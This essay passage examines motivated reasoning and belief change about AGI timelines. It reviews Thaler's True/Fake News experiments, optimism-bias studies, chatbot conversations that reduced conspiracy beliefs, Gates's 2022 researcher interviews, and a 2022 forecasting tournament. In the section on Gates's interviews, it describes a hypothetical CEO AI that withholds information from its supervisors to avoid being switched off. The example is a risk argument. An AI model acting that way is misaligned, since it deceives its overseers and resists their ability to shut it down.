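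Their beliefs about the claim itself move in the same direction, from 5% to 11% and from 95% to 98%. If another source of equally doubtful quality then reported that the claim was false, both readers would return to where they began. So in this simple model, reasonable people can rate two conflicting studies very differently but shouldn't move further apart after reading both. Polarisation would have been the better evidence of bias in the death-penalty experiment, and it was the result that Miller and colleagues failed to find when they measured it directly. (Even polarisation wouldn't be proof, since more elaborate Bayesian models can produce it.)

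James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. Someone who dismisses a report on global warming may want its conclusion to be false, or may want the truth but distrust climate scientists. Both people would give the same answers in many experiments. A different messenger might persuade the distrustful person, but may do little to persuade someone who dislikes the conclusion.

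Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard experimental designs because both can change more than the participant's motives. In one, researchers describe the same method as having reached either a welcome or an unwelcome political conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a source the participant either supports or opposes politically. Participants often already think an unwelcome conclusion is unlikely, and they may have honest reasons for finding the other side less reliable.

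An experiment on AI timelines could have the same flaw. If the head of an AI company and an academic critic of the industry both predict AGI by 2030, a listener who believes only the critic may just distrust the executive because the company is trying to raise money.

### A test with nothing to learn

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids these problems by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 with about 1,000 people in the United States. Participants first answered a factual question with the median of their belief, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. For one question, they read that the country had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the figure for 2016, at the end of his presidency.

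After each participant guessed a number, a computer randomly picked either True News, which always sent a correct message, or Fake News, which always sent a false one. The participant saw either "the answer is greater than your guess" or "the answer is less than your guess", without learning which source sent it. They then stated the probability that it came from True News. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

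A participant might receive the message that the answer is greater than 60. True News would send it if the rate was above 60, and Fake News would send it if the rate was below 60. The participant considers each of these 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the message shouldn't change their opinion of the source. The same is true of the opposite message.

This holds whatever the participant believed beforehand, because the message refers to their own median. A Republican who guesses 80 and a Democrat who guesses 50 are in the same position. It also holds for people who habitually react too little or too much to evidence, since there is no evidence here to react to. But a participant who wants the murder rate to have risen under Obama has a motive to trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" one.

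Thaler asked about nine political topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws, and predicted in advance which answers each party's supporters would prefer. On average, supporters rated a message favouring their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one against it. The average rating was 57%, which implies roughly 62% for favourable messages and 53% for unfavourable ones. Thaler found the gap on eight of the nine topics, and it was wider among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

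In Thaler's model, a motivated person applies Bayes' rule but acts as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for the conclusion they prefer. These averages imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for that imaginary evidence. This is weaker than most of the real evidence in the earlier examples, but it could add up if it accompanied every article a person read.

Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. If someone's guess was too high, the Fake News message told them the answer was even higher. Thaler argues that people's errors partly reflect earlier motivated reasoning, which would explain why they trust messages that make those errors worse.

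The test depends on people reporting their true medians. Someone who isn't sure what a median is might report an average instead, which would matter if they thought extreme values were more plausible on one side than on the other. Thaler also asked for upper and lower bounds, and the results were similar for guesses exactly halfway between them. Some people might have given partisan answers to make a political point, but they could have done that in their first guess and would then have had no reason to move further. People who gave a second guess after the message still followed it more often when it favoured their party.

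A harder explanation to rule out is that people made a hasty first guess, then moved towards their party's position when they saw the question again. Thaler thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because participants spent about as long on unwelcome messages as on welcome ones.

### Whether people prefer good news

Someone who dreads AGI might want to believe it is far away. That desire would probably bias their judgment if people generally gave good news more weight than bad, but psychologists disagree about whether people do.

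Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated all 80 again. They revised their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate (good news) than when it was higher (bad news). Each extra point of gap between the first estimate and the average went with 0.72 points of extra revision after good news, compared with 0.33 after bad news. Participants remembered both kinds of news equally well, so forgetting didn't explain the difference.

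In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue that this pattern is a statistical artefact. One problem is that a participant's own risk can differ from the average. Suppose a non-smoker puts their own risk of an illness at 10% and the average at 30%, then gets the good news that the average is 20%. If they keep the same odds ratio between their own risk and the average, their estimate should fall to about 6%. But the original design compares the 20% with their own 10%, so it classes the figure as bad news and counts the lower estimate as a failure to accept it. Shah and colleagues ran simulations and five experiments, and found no optimistic updating. They add that every available method of analysis has serious weaknesses.

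Sharot's side defended the finding in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, which attributes Shah and colleagues' results to faults in their methods and concludes that the bias remains once these are corrected. Burton and colleagues, a group that included some of the same critics, then reported lopsided updating even for neutral events. A preference for good news can't explain that, so the result, if it held, would cast doubt on the method. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test on 100 people, using neutral events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no asymmetry. They still found none after removing the quarter of cases that might have been misclassified in the way the non-smoker's was.

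Other results also conflict. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports that 27 participants revised their estimates about one point more after good news than after bad, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have revised about one point more after bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people generally revise too little, and argues that much of the evidence for optimism is doubtful. In a study of 109 people, *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found that 43% gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad, a difference that could be due to chance.

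These experiments mostly concern people's own futures, but *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) applied the True News and Fake News test to facts about the wider world, such as how many children survive a form of leukaemia. Across two experiments, more than 1,500 participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so even a modest preference for good news is unlikely. In the experiment that also covered politics and participants' own performance, they gave a 5-point advantage to news that supported their party and an 8.5-point advantage to news that they had done better than expected.

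People in these experiments seem to have protected their political side and their self-image more than their hopes for the world. The results may not carry over exactly to AGI, because its arrival concerns a person's own career and safety as well as the world. They still suggest that researchers looking for biased timelines should examine people who have publicly predicted a date, or whose colleagues all predict the same one, at least as closely as people who are frightened.

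### Firmly held beliefs that moved

Psychologists often treat belief in conspiracy theories as hard to change, since believers may want the theories to be true and can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the plot. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 review, found that about half of the attempts to reduce belief used priming, such as prompting people to think analytically before they answered. Ten of 15 priming attempts had a detectable effect, but the effects were mostly small.

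In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a larger effect from conversations with an AI model. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed the theory with the model, which was instructed to argue against it with evidence, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% of its starting level on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation because the study had a control group, and politeness is a less likely one because the reduction lasted.

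Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a conversation's effect on people's beliefs depends on who they think they are talking to. Their 955 participants each had a two-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an expert, whom many took to be human. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale, or about 12%, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5 points. The study detected no difference in effect between the two groups.

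These figures are less secure than the 2024 result. Every group received counterarguments, and the researchers kept only people who were at least 50% confident at the start, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so that rating can't show whether the change lasted.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) disagree about the AI label, concluding in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots work despite people perceiving them as AI, rather than because of it. Beliefs still fell in both studies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that believers ignore all contrary evidence.

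It is less clear that a similar conversation would change someone's AGI timeline. Conspiracy theorists often rely on specific claims about the past, such as what a document contained or how a building fell, which a well-informed opponent can answer. Nobody can yet check a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2040. Facts about AI progress may correct a mistaken reason for a forecast, but people can agree on those facts and still extrapolate differently.

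Ordinary political beliefs also change when people see evidence. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers with competing theories about which political groups are most rigid. They listed 44 measures of rigidity but could agree on only one, which was how far people revise a belief in the direction of the evidence they receive.

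Across two studies, 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. For example, some rated the statement that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents, while others rated a comparable statement that favoured Republicans. Everyone then saw research supporting the statement they had rated, credited to a source that left and right trusted about equally, and rated the statement again. Depending on the topic and the study, 54% to 68% of people moved towards the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away. Liberals and conservatives both moved 13 to 20 points towards the evidence on average. Conservatives moved two or three points less than liberals, and people with more extreme politics moved slightly less than moderates.

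Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that demand effects may have influenced some answers and that they didn't test whether the changes lasted. They also had no control group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence. Their measure doesn't show how much people should have changed their answers. Someone who jumps from 50 to 95 after a one-sentence summary of a study counts as very flexible, though Bayes' rule might justify only a much smaller change.

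### Applying Thaler's design to an AGI date

Thaler suggests that researchers can use the True News test with any factual question that has a numerical answer. The year AGI will arrive doesn't qualify yet. Nobody knows it, so a researcher couldn't ensure that True News messages were correct or pay people for being right.

The researcher could instead ask about a known fact that bears on when AGI will arrive, such as the median year in which a panel of AI experts expects it. A participant who guessed 2045 would then read either that the experts' median was earlier or that it was later, and would judge whether the message came from True News. Someone who only wanted to know the answer would have no reason to trust one message more than the other. If people known for short timelines trusted "earlier" more, and known sceptics trusted "later" more, motivated reasoning would be a likely explanation.

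This would test what people want experts to believe, which may differ from what they want to be true. A participant who has a low opinion of the experts might enjoy hearing that they expect AGI in 2030. Questions about AI progress itself would help, such as how much the best model's score on a particular test rose over the past year.

The researcher could also ask about the arrival date directly by having people imagine a source that knows it. But the researcher couldn't then pay people for accuracy, and the question would have to assume that AGI will arrive, so that everyone has a median year to report.

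Skewed beliefs would be a bigger problem in a study of AGI timelines than in Thaler's experiment. Beliefs about AGI have a long tail of late dates, so the year a person considers most likely may come well before their median. Suppose a participant gives 2040 as the most likely year but thinks there is a 65% chance that AGI will arrive later. If they initially considered both sources equally likely, they should put the probability that the source is True News at 65% after a "later" message and 35% after an "earlier" one. That 30-point gap would appear even without motivated reasoning, and it is more than three times the gap Thaler found on political topics.

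Before showing any message, the researcher should therefore ask whether participants would be equally willing to bet that AGI will arrive before or after the median year they gave, and let them change their answer if they would not. Comparing sceptics with people who have short timelines would also help. If both groups misreport their medians in the same way, the error should affect them about equally, and the remaining difference between them would be better evidence of motivated reasoning.

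The researcher would have to decide in advance what each group wants to believe, as Thaler did for the two parties. It would make sense to record how participants would feel if AGI arrived soon and whether they have publicly predicted a date, to show whether fear or reputation affects their beliefs more.

The test would also need a lot of data. Thaler measured the 9-point gap with a standard error of 0.6 points, using about 7,900 ratings on political topics. With 100 people and one question each, the standard error would be around five points, so the experiment would miss a bias of that size more often than not. AI experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, so a researcher would probably have to ask each one about many dates and measures of progress.

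## Interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked whether and when they expected AGI, then presented arguments that it would be dangerous and discussed them. (Field later drew the statements for the expert survey from these conversations.)

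The low response rate, which Gates recalled as under 5%, limited the benefit of random selection and favoured friendly people with time to spare. Gates's emails offered payment for a conversation about the benefits, risks and future of AI, and didn't mention AI safety. The sample was also young, with an estimated median age of 30, and 38 of the 97 were PhD students. People willing to spend an hour discussing the distant future with a stranger may be easier to persuade than their colleagues.

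### What Gates asked, and in what order

Gates defined AGI loosely, as a very general system with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Gates introduced the question with a short case for expecting such systems. Deep learning had taken off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and ten years later the language model GPT-3 could write text, translate and do some coding. Gates said AI might reach full generality if money, talent and better hardware kept coming, but might also hit a ceiling and need a new approach. The researchers then said whether they thought AGI would ever happen and, if so, when.

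The researchers' first recorded timelines were therefore responses to an argument about timelines. The closest earlier measure was a question about what the world would look like in 50 years or more, which many people could answer without mentioning AGI.

Gates then presented the two arguments about risk. The first concerned alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Gates described telling a CEO AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and asked whether such a system would miss its designers' intentions in dangerous ways. The second concerned instrumental incentives, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. In Gates's example, the CEO AI had to send its human supervisors a one-page memo for approval, and left out anything that might lead them to switch it off. In a June 2022 talk that set out the same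 arguments, Gates (2022) illustrated the second with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

Neither argument is very relevant to when AGI will arrive, and the same is true of most arguments about existential risk. The remarks about AlexNet and GPT-3 were relevant, but many machine-learning researchers would have known those facts already.

### What researchers expected in early 2022

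Seventy-three of the 97 researchers (75%) said at some point that AGI would happen, and 21 (22%) said only that it never would. Among those who expected it, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. These figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers. *Interviews* reports that the most common reason for answering "never" was that the person couldn't see AGI coming out of current progress in AI.

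The researchers gave these answers about nine months before ChatGPT came out. None of the dozen or so who worked in natural-language processing, the field that produced GPT-3, gave a date for AGI within 50 years. With so few people, this may be partly chance.

The categories are also too coarse to show most changes of mind. A researcher who moved from 180 years to 60 would stay in the same category. One person sorted most of the answers, without blinding, and Gates corrected some of the sorting but didn't check all of it. An answer of "50-plus years" could reasonably have gone into any of three categories.

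### Nine people who gave both answers

Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, 21 said only that, and nine also gave a time by which it might. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. These nine, about 9% of the sample, are the clearest sign in the data that anyone's view on whether AGI will arrive may have changed during an interview. Another 12 researchers gave more than one answer about when it would arrive.

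| Answers recorded for one researcher | Researchers |
|---|---|
| One period, or a wide range only | 51 |
| "Won't happen" only | 21 |
| A wide range and at least one narrower period | 10 |
| "Won't happen" and a period | 9 |
| Two different periods, with no wide range | 2 |
| No period recorded | 4 |

The ten who gave both a wide range and something narrower may not have changed their minds, because someone can say that AGI might take anywhere from 20 to 500 years and then offer 80 as a best guess. That leaves the nine, plus two people who gave different periods without any such explanation.

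Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that "won't happen" came first in each, so those four researchers moved towards expecting AGI. The team didn't publish the order for the other five researchers, who could have moved away from expecting it.

Even in the four checked cases, the researchers may have changed their wording rather than their beliefs. People sometimes say "never" when they mean "not with anything we have now", then name a distant date when pressed. If they gave the date right after the opening remarks about AI progress, the arguments about risk can't have prompted it. But some of them may have reconsidered. Gates had the impression that people who hadn't thought about AGI before were more likely to revise their estimates, as one would expect if they held their views loosely.

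The researchers gave mixed answers about risk more often than about whether AGI would arrive. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 gave both answers. The same calculation for instrumental incentives gives at least 15 of 91. These figures are about twice the number who gave mixed answers on whether AGI would arrive, but they don't show that opinions about risk were twice as changeable. The risk arguments were new to many of the researchers, and a person can easily accept one part of an argument and reject another.

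### Two interviews in full

The published transcripts help show how such a conversation could leave a timeline unchanged. In *Interview with cvgig*, from 24 March 2022, an anonymous computational neuroscientist told Gates that current methods were very unlikely to produce AGI. The neuroscientist said that AI was improving exponentially, but that any curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at the start. The neuroscientist estimated 50-plus years but, when Gates asked, didn't know whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand.

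Gates then argued the point for several minutes, saying that OpenAI and DeepMind had obtained results Gates wouldn't have expected, and might keep doing so without understanding their own systems. The neuroscientist called the results extremely impressive but remained sceptical. Participants rarely raise the possibility of motivated reasoning unprompted, but this one said that scaling up existing systems wasn't the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response".

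The neuroscientist was much more receptive to the risk arguments. They completely agreed with the one about alignment, and thought a system built to maximise profit could go wrong in many ways. Asked what would persuade them to work on the problem, they said they would need to believe that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, or see "huge evidence" that such systems were near. Gates replied that the danger probably wasn't immediate and that one paper had put the date at around 2060. In the June talk, Gates cited a similar figure from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task within about 45 years.

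This was the only new evidence about timing that came up after the risk arguments, and the conversation immediately turned to the neuroscientist's own priorities. Gates never asked for the date again. At the end, the neuroscientist said they hadn't particularly changed their mind about anything. They had accepted much of the case that AGI would be dangerous, but still thought the matter could wait because AGI was far off.

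In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates spoke to a professor who had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI. Duvenaud expected that in five or ten years expensive AI systems could do some professional work reasonably well, and that a rapid transformation would follow five or ten years after that. Less than two minutes later, he explained that these were the most likely dates in a skewed distribution, and added perhaps another 10 or 20 years. Someone scoring the transcript might have recorded that his forecast had moved a decade or more later, but he had only summarised the same belief in a different way.

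Gates asked Duvenaud about timelines once and didn't go through the alignment and incentive arguments, which Duvenaud knew well. The interview left Duvenaud newly uncertain about how mainstream their own views were among AI safety researchers, but this change of belief wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Neither Duvenaud nor the neuroscientist said that AGI would never happen, so their transcripts can't show what happened in the nine mixed cases.

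### What the researchers said had changed

Gates ended many of the interviews by asking people whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said yes (41%), 22 said no and 12 were unclear. The 41% is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated with the interview. If the other 39 would all have said no, the figure would be 25% (24 of 97). That is a lower bound, because Gates only began asking the question routinely in later interviews, and some people interviewed earlier might have said yes.

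On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. The other 11, among them Duvenaud and the neuroscientist, had already agreed to have their transcripts published, and Gates didn't contact them again. In the email, Gates requested permission to publish and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two people (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported new actions. If the four who didn't reply had all said no to the first question, the share reporting a lasting effect would be 49%.

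None of these questions mentioned timelines. "Your beliefs" could refer to beliefs about the date of AGI, the difficulty of alignment, or the existence of a research field the person had never heard of. Before the interview, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so the interview introduced many of them to at least the field of alignment.

The answers also show that people interpreted the question loosely. Of the 19 people who said in the interview that they hadn't changed their minds and later replied to the email, seven reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who accepted the alignment argument were, if anything, less likely to report a lasting effect (45%, compared with about 60% of everybody else). That gap could easily be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that "lasting effect" meant "the arguments convinced me", and some people may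 have reported one just because they found the conversation interesting.

People who said in the interview that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions. This suggests that they weren't just being polite in the interview, although agreeable people would tend to say yes both times. But none of the 11 people who had shown interest in alignment research and later replied to the email reported doing anything new.

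In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, posted in May 2022, Gates compares the interviews to therapy, saying that the interviewer's manner and relationship with the researcher affect how open the researcher is, separately from the strength of the arguments. Gates also warns that researchers with established careers are harder to persuade than campaigners tend to expect. A friendly interviewer who plainly cares about AI risk and personally sends the follow-up email is also likely to cause demand effects.

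A second timeline question in July would have helped, but it couldn't have isolated the effect of the interviews, because Gates had no control group and many of the researchers would have seen the news about AI that spring. In April and May 2022, several companies released unusually capable systems, including PaLM, a large language model, and Gato, which could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. Gates showed in the June talk that the community forecast for a weak form of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved earlier during those two months, to 2030.

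### Accepting the arguments and expecting AGI

Researchers who accepted the risk arguments were more likely to expect AGI at some point. The correlations were modest, at 0.28 for the alignment argument and 0.27 for the instrumental incentives argument. They do not establish that persuading people about the danger also persuades them that AGI is coming.

Most people answered the timeline question before they heard the risk arguments from Gates, so accepting those arguments during the interview can't explain their first answer. Some had met the arguments years earlier and might have been influenced then, but the interviews contain no record of what they believed before that.

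Beliefs about AGI could instead affect whether people accept the arguments. Both arguments start from a hypothetical CEO AI, and someone who thinks such an AI is impossible may dismiss the rest. The project's team noticed that nearly everyone who accepted the arguments expected AGI, while many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. They took this as a hint that belief in AGI is close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. This asymmetry is weak evidence, because more people expected AGI (73) than accepted the alignment argument (55). Even if the two beliefs were unrelated, about 78% of those who accepted the argument would have expected AGI, while about 58% of those who expected AGI would have accepted the argument.

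Researchers who expected AGI within 50 years and those who expected it more than 200 years away were both more likely to call the alignment argument valid than those who gave dates in between. The groups were small, so this pattern may not mean anything.

Other differences between the researchers could explain part of the link between expecting AGI and accepting the arguments. Those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to do both, while those in computer vision were less likely to expect AGI and tended to be sceptical about alignment. The scoring may also have strengthened the link. Researchers counted as expecting AGI if they ever said it would happen, and as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid, whatever else they said. A talkative or accommodating person who wavered on everything would therefore have counted as a yes on both.

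Gates could have tested for an effect on timelines by asking a random half of the researchers about AGI's arrival only after they had heard the risk arguments.

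## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Gates talked to each researcher for about an hour and asked for an AGI date only once. Later that year, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants tried to change each other's minds and were paid for persuading well. Roughly half were experts on these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The experts were far more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, at both the start and the end of the tournament.

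### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament. Karger described four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

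Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each also received a random selection from 45 other questions, on subjects such as AI progress and the future of democracy, and could answer more.

The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside for bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which pays people most on average if they state the probability they believe.

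Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. A small bonus for being right about 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone, so the organisers also asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for getting close. Karger's team had tried this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. Those who earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those who earned it for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people who earned nothing. But most of the published estimates for 2100 are participants' own opinions, which were not rewarded in this way.

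### What moved between the stages

The median AI expert began with a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and finished at 3%. The median superforecaster began at 0.5% and finished at 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimate, as the superforecasters also moved slightly down. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

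Going from 6% to 3% is equivalent to seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which is a large update for people who already knew the subject. But the debate may not have caused it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change was statistically significant only if each forecast counted as independent, which is doubtful because the participants spent months reading one another's forecasts. The experts may also have been responding to news that more people were working on AI safety. The tournament had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of that news.

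Many experts also left before the end. According to a reader's comment under the institute's 2023 post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Dropout on that scale can change the median forecast even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if seven experts start at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20%, their median is 6%. If those at 2%, 6%, 15% and 20% leave, the median of the other three is 3%. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, but he calls dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

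The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, raised the same issue. It released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and a second evaluation three days later. According to *Deep Analysis*, in which the AI model Claude compares the evaluations with the later journal article, the evaluators asked whether the organisers had dealt adequately with dropout and criticised the lack of statistical inference. They also asked whether displaying "prior forecasts" had anchored people, that is, pulled their answers towards numbers they had seen. Anchoring could have kept people close to their own earlier forecasts, or moved them towards their teammates' forecasts even if they didn't find the arguments convincing.

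All these changes concern risk. The organisers reported only final forecasts for the questions about AGI. Karger says that on the 45 other questions, too few people gave both an initial and a later forecast to measure convergence. The AGI questions were apparently among those 45, since only about 30 superforecasters and a dozen or so experts answered them. So the tournament can't show whether four months of argument changed anyone's timeline.

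The teams did argue about when AGI would arrive, and Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, collected their reasons. One team traced its disagreement to whether people extrapolated from the impressive AI models of the past year or two or from about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. The same team noted that Metaculus forecasts had moved to earlier dates, as had the forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known report on timelines. Other teams argued that current methods couldn't reach AGI without another breakthrough. Several of these points bear directly on the date, unlike the arguments about control that Gates presented, so they gave participants some reason to revise their forecasts.

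### How much the wording mattered

One AGI question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year, which left the definition to him. Bostrom was born in 1973, so for 2100 forecasters presumably had to predict what he would have said if he were still alive. Another question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, expert questions across many fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

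Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants again. This time they defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as such systems would. They defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. They also asked about growth of that size by 2100, without mentioning AI.

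| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year for passing the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Survey: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Survey: 15% growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

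Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance of Bostrom's AGI by 2070. In the survey, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, which is lower than their tournament figure for 2050. If a researcher had asked the tournament question before a debate and the survey question after it, the debate would have appeared to make people far more sceptical.

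The difference could have causes other than the definition. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the survey, and those who chose to forecast AGI during the tournament may have expected it sooner than the rest. The survey also involved no payment or discussion. ChatGPT came out while the survey was under way, but that should have raised the survey's figure, if anything.

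The two growth questions are easier to compare because they came from the same survey and were apparently answered by the same people. Growth of more than 15% by 2070 is also growth of more than 15% by 2100, so nobody should give the later date a lower probability. Yet the median fell from 3.8% for 2070 to 3% for 2100 among superforecasters, from 16% to 10% among all experts, and from 15% to 5% among AI experts. No median could have fallen if everyone had answered consistently. The phrase "transformative AI" may have made such growth seem more likely by making people imagine a particular way of reaching it.

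Of the questions the organisers asked twice in the same words, the growth question is also the closest to a timeline question. Superforecasters gave 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' figure fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts answered in the tournament and 58 in the survey, so the drop may only reflect the change in who answered.

The format of an answer can matter more than the definition. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, whereas four months of debate had only halved the experts' estimate. Karger suspects many people can't easily tell very small probabilities apart. When the team removed the lowest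 examples, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained.

### The case for confirmation seeking

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the lasting disagreement would be puzzling among Bayesian agents but makes more sense if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on questions where they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

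On this account, people forecasting AI benchmark results for 2024 have a reason to look for signs that they are wrong, because everyone will soon see the answer. That reason is missing when the question is extinction by 2100, so each side can spend its effort collecting support for its own view.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but unremarkable short-range ones. These people also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk, as people might if they had mostly noticed support for their own view. The institute had also reported in 2023 that the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

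Neither piece of evidence is decisive, because people with different theories of the world can make similar forecasts for next year and very different ones for 2100. If one person expects something to grow by 3% a year and another by 10%, their forecasts differ by about 7% after one year. After 78 years, the first expects tenfold growth and the second about 1,700-fold. Karger similarly said in the interview that it is very hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near its beginning.

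Overestimating other people's worry can also be reasonable at first, since someone alarmed by the evidence should expect others who have seen it to be alarmed too. It is harder to excuse after months of reading teammates' forecasts. But the link between predicting others well and giving low estimates may exist partly because people assume that others think as they do, which makes those with typical views the best at predicting the group.

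Confirmation seeking should also affect sceptics, but both of these findings concern worried participants. A more direct test would be whether debate brought people closer together on questions due to resolve in 2024 than on questions about 2100, but there are too few repeated forecasts to check this. The tournament also did not include anything like Thaler's True News test.

### Other reasons why people might not have moved

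Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered waiting more than a week for replies, and one had forgotten the question by then. That person's team had about a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes.

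Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had similar complaints. Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's account at length in *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also didn't notice any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, although each participant saw only a small part of the tournament.

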